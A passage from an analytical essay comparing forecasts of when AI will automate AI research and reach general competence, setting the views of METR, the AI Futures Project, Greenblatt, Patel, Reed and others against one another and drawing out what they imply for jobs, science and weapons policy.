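METR's report on Anthropic then led the group to move its dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

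The group takes METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line now gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and extrapolating Anthropic employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. When the group keeps only the runs of its full model that match the 1.7 speedup, the median is February 2027. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

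The simple extrapolations stop at the superhuman AI researcher. To forecast beyond that point, the group relies on the full model, whose predictions had just been badly wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports that the doubling METR found was on "well specified tasks", so METR's evidence bears more directly on AI research than on other fields.

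Figures from other companies are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. From June to October, the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different companies.

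### An uneven researcher

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects AI research to be automated by systems whose abilities are uneven and unlike a human's. He thinks language models are strong in crystallised intelligence, meaning knowledge and practised methods, and weaker in fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something unfamiliar. Heavy training on the relevant tasks could make up for that weakness in AI research. He expects AI to become better than people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after AI research is fully automated.

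Models' abilities vary widely even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite would therefore have a 200-hour horizon on easily checked tasks, but only a three- to five-hour horizon on ordinary company work. If practice on checkable tasks carries over so incompletely within software, it probably won't carry over fully to other fields.

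A critic asked Greenblatt where fluid intelligence would come from if the automated researchers had little of it. He answered that huge numbers of them, doing the current kind of research faster, would probably find a way to produce it. People have often built machines with abilities they lacked, so this argument isn't circular, but it assumes that today's methods can produce the missing ability. Greenblatt's forecast gives about a quarter of its weight to this argument, half to trends in the automation of AI research, and the last quarter to trends in fluid intelligence itself.

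According to Zvi, he had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so his calendar dates may change, but the wait of 0.25 to 4 years could stay the same.

Greenblatt warns against estimating the wait between automated AI research and general superiority by subtracting one median date from the other. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be automated in 2, 6 or 10 years. Whenever that happens, general superiority has a two-in-three chance of following one year later and a one-in-three chance of following 10 years later. The median wait is then one year, but the median date for general superiority is 11 years away, five years after the median for AI research. The gap between the medians is longer than the median wait because the possible 10-year wait pushes back the median date for general superiority.

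An earlier date for the automated coder doesn't always come with an earlier date for top-expert-dominating AI. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong copy of the April forecast, expects the first slightly earlier than Lifland does and the second later.

### What counts as general

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, partly because it counts AI as generally intelligent only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

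Someone who held both median views would give a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and would reach 50% only some years later. To qualify, AI must overtake the professionals in every such occupation, so 495 out of 500, for example, wouldn't be enough. An expert could therefore expect automated coding in 2028 and still answer 2050 because a few jobs are harder for AI. But the panel might equally expect slow progress everywhere, so the 2050 answer doesn't show how much spillover the experts expect. They answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report.

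Two Metaculus questions have much less demanding criteria. In July 2026 the forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general" system. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass an imitation test by text chat, a test of common sense in language and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. To meet the harder criteria, a system has to pass a longer imitation test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve difficult programming problems and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

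Part of the four-year gap therefore reflects how long forecasters expect robotics to take. Neither question requires a system to run a company or treat patients competently, so a system could meet the criteria for both and still be far from doing most professional work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, sets the threshold differently, at the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects AI with a human-like ability to learn within "the next decade or two".

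| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Assumption about spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A leading developer would give up its software engineers before it gave up AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Little needed, since developers train on coding |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human researchers without AI | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Research taste improves with general capability |
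| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Better AI research soon raises ability in all fields |
| Greenblatt | AI is better than people at everything | 0.25–4 years after full automation of AI research | Limited at first, until automated researchers find better methods |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Unstated, and the slowest occupation sets the date |
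| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes three language and mathematics tests and learns a video game | August 2028 | Little needed |
| Metaculus, "first general" | One system passes broader tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 | Some needed, including progress in robotics |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI fully automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs | About 2035–2045 | Weak until models can learn on the job |

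### Why build skills one at a time?

Patel doubts that anyone close to building a human-like learner would train models as developers do now. Companies build RL environments, which are scored practice tasks, to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. A new employee doesn't need to have practiced with every program the office might use. Patel argues that building these environments is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that general intelligence isn't imminent if they won't.

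Some of Patel's opponents reply that developers only need to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so developers who teach such skills must expect to need them for their own sake.

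But a developer could expect to have a model that learns like a person in three years and still want to sell one that uses Excel today. Training a model to use Excel is worthwhile if it pays for itself in six months, even if that training later becomes obsolete. Patel's evidence supports Burnham's view that each gain must be paid for, at least at present, but it is weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in three years.

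Training skills into a model could also be more efficient than having every copy learn them again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel argues that the biologist does many such tasks, and that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. A human worker can learn each task from a short explanation, without anyone building a training set.

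### Practice that leaves no record

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce expertise in all fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated system could keep raising its benchmark scores while its ability outside the laboratory barely improved.

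Reed starts from the claim that skill in a domain requires practice in that domain. For most jobs, the training text contains advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary with no games. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work itself and enormous amounts of it are public.

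A model that learned more from each example would still need some examples. Reed's test case is choosing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war. He thinks AI could already help people design drones faster, but doubts that it could design a better one by itself without getting soldiers' opinions or seeing prototypes crash.

Reed thinks simulated practice has two problems. First, a system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Even in programming, where automatic checks are unusually good, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some information about a market doesn't exist until customers react to a product, so no system could work it out beforehand, however intelligent it was.

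These arguments are convincing for skills that depend on local facts or other people's reactions, but the claim about practice is too strong. Opus 5 got better at writing exploits, apparently without security training, which shows that practice in one field can substitute for practice in a closely related one. Reed also cites the card game Dominion as something models can write about well but play badly. Since then, frontier models have passed the median human at Earthborne Rangers, though perhaps after practice on similar games.

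Reed's isolated data centre is also an extreme case. Developers already sell their models to companies in many industries, and some customers may share data. A reader of the essay suggested that developers could begin where deployment is easiest and let general ability grow from those deployments. If so, Reed would be right about the source of progress but might overestimate the delay.

### Can many environments produce a general learner?

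The most direct reply to Patel and Reed is that training skill by skill may eventually become unnecessary. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, argued in 2025 that RL could repeat the history of pretraining. Early language models needed separate fine-tuning for each task. GPT-3 learned from a much larger and more varied collection of text and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Similarly, a model trained in thousands of varied environments might learn how to approach an unfamiliar one.

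The analogy with pretraining is reasonable, but pretraining text covered nearly every subject from the start, while a set of training environments contains only tasks that someone has turned into scored exercises. If those tasks all reward quick, checkable results, a model may become very good at new tasks of that kind but remain poor at judging a year-long strategy.

An early experiment gives the idea some support. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on a huge variety of computer-generated games in a three-dimensional world, and the agents could make progress in new games such as hide and seek. But all the games shared the same basic physics and controls, so this was transfer between fairly similar tasks.

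A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same total number of tasks, taken from 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of environment, and compare them on kinds that none had seen. If scores rose steeply with variety, Mechanize's argument would look much stronger. Reed thinks AI companies would have demonstrated such generalisation by now if they had it. They might prefer to keep it secret, but a public demonstration would help them raise money.

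Developers could also train models on every task that matters instead of building a general learner. Reed cites Mechanize's description of an environment as a week's work for one engineer, aimed at a single failure in a frontier model. At that rate, 10 environments for each of 1,000 occupations would take 10,000 weeks, or about 200 engineer-years, which a large developer could easily afford. But if a million workplaces each had one peculiar task like the biologist's, building an environment for each would take 20,000 engineer-years, and the tasks would have changed before the engineers finished.

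The AI Futures forecast could come true even with weak spillover if automated engineers built training environments for many fields at once. The engineers would still need a way to score the work. This might be easy for a tax return, but in judging a peace negotiation, an automated engineer would be little better than the model it was training.

### Jobs, research and weapons

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI would become able to do most office jobs within a year or so after it can do AI research, so the order in which it can do them hardly matters. Employers would take longer to adopt the systems, and jobs that need manual work or a legal licence would last longer. In Greenblatt's view, AI could fully replace AI researchers while some lawyers and managers were still better than any machine, though perhaps only for a few months.

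If Patel and Reed are right, AI will develop by Ngo's task-based route and will be late to learn work that depends on a particular workplace, even work a new graduate can learn in a month. Reed expects companies that own detailed records of real work to gain bargaining power, and suggests that AI developers may take over whole industries one at a time to get the experience they need. Sciences that can test ideas on a computer would advance faster than those that must wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

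Weak spillover would also let AI speed up some weapons research before it could give good advice on using the results. Writing a software exploit gives immediate feedback, because the attack either works or fails. Deciding whether a government should use the exploit, keep it for later or tell the software's maker requires judging how rivals will respond, perhaps years from now. Such decisions are rare, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Wei Dai's worry about AI's strategic and philosophical competence applies to these decisions.

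Reed's drone example suggests that physical weapons would advance less evenly, because AI could speed up the development of guidance software long before it could choose the best drone design without help from the front line. That would delay some of the danger, but the software would still improve faster than the advice.

Even a short delay could matter if research was moving quickly. If AI made weapons research five times as fast but couldn't give good strategic advice until two years later, governments would face what would have been ten years' worth of new weapons at the old pace before they had that advice. Greenblatt's range of 0.25 to 4 years would give about 1 to 20 years' worth. People could still advise governments during that time, with AI's help on the parts it does well, but there would be more decisions to make and less time for each.

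The forecasts also imply that governments should watch different things. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they expect the decisive progress to happen inside the laboratories in 2027. Reed thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated research inside AI companies, because he thinks broad competence would come through slow, visible deployment in the rest of the economy.
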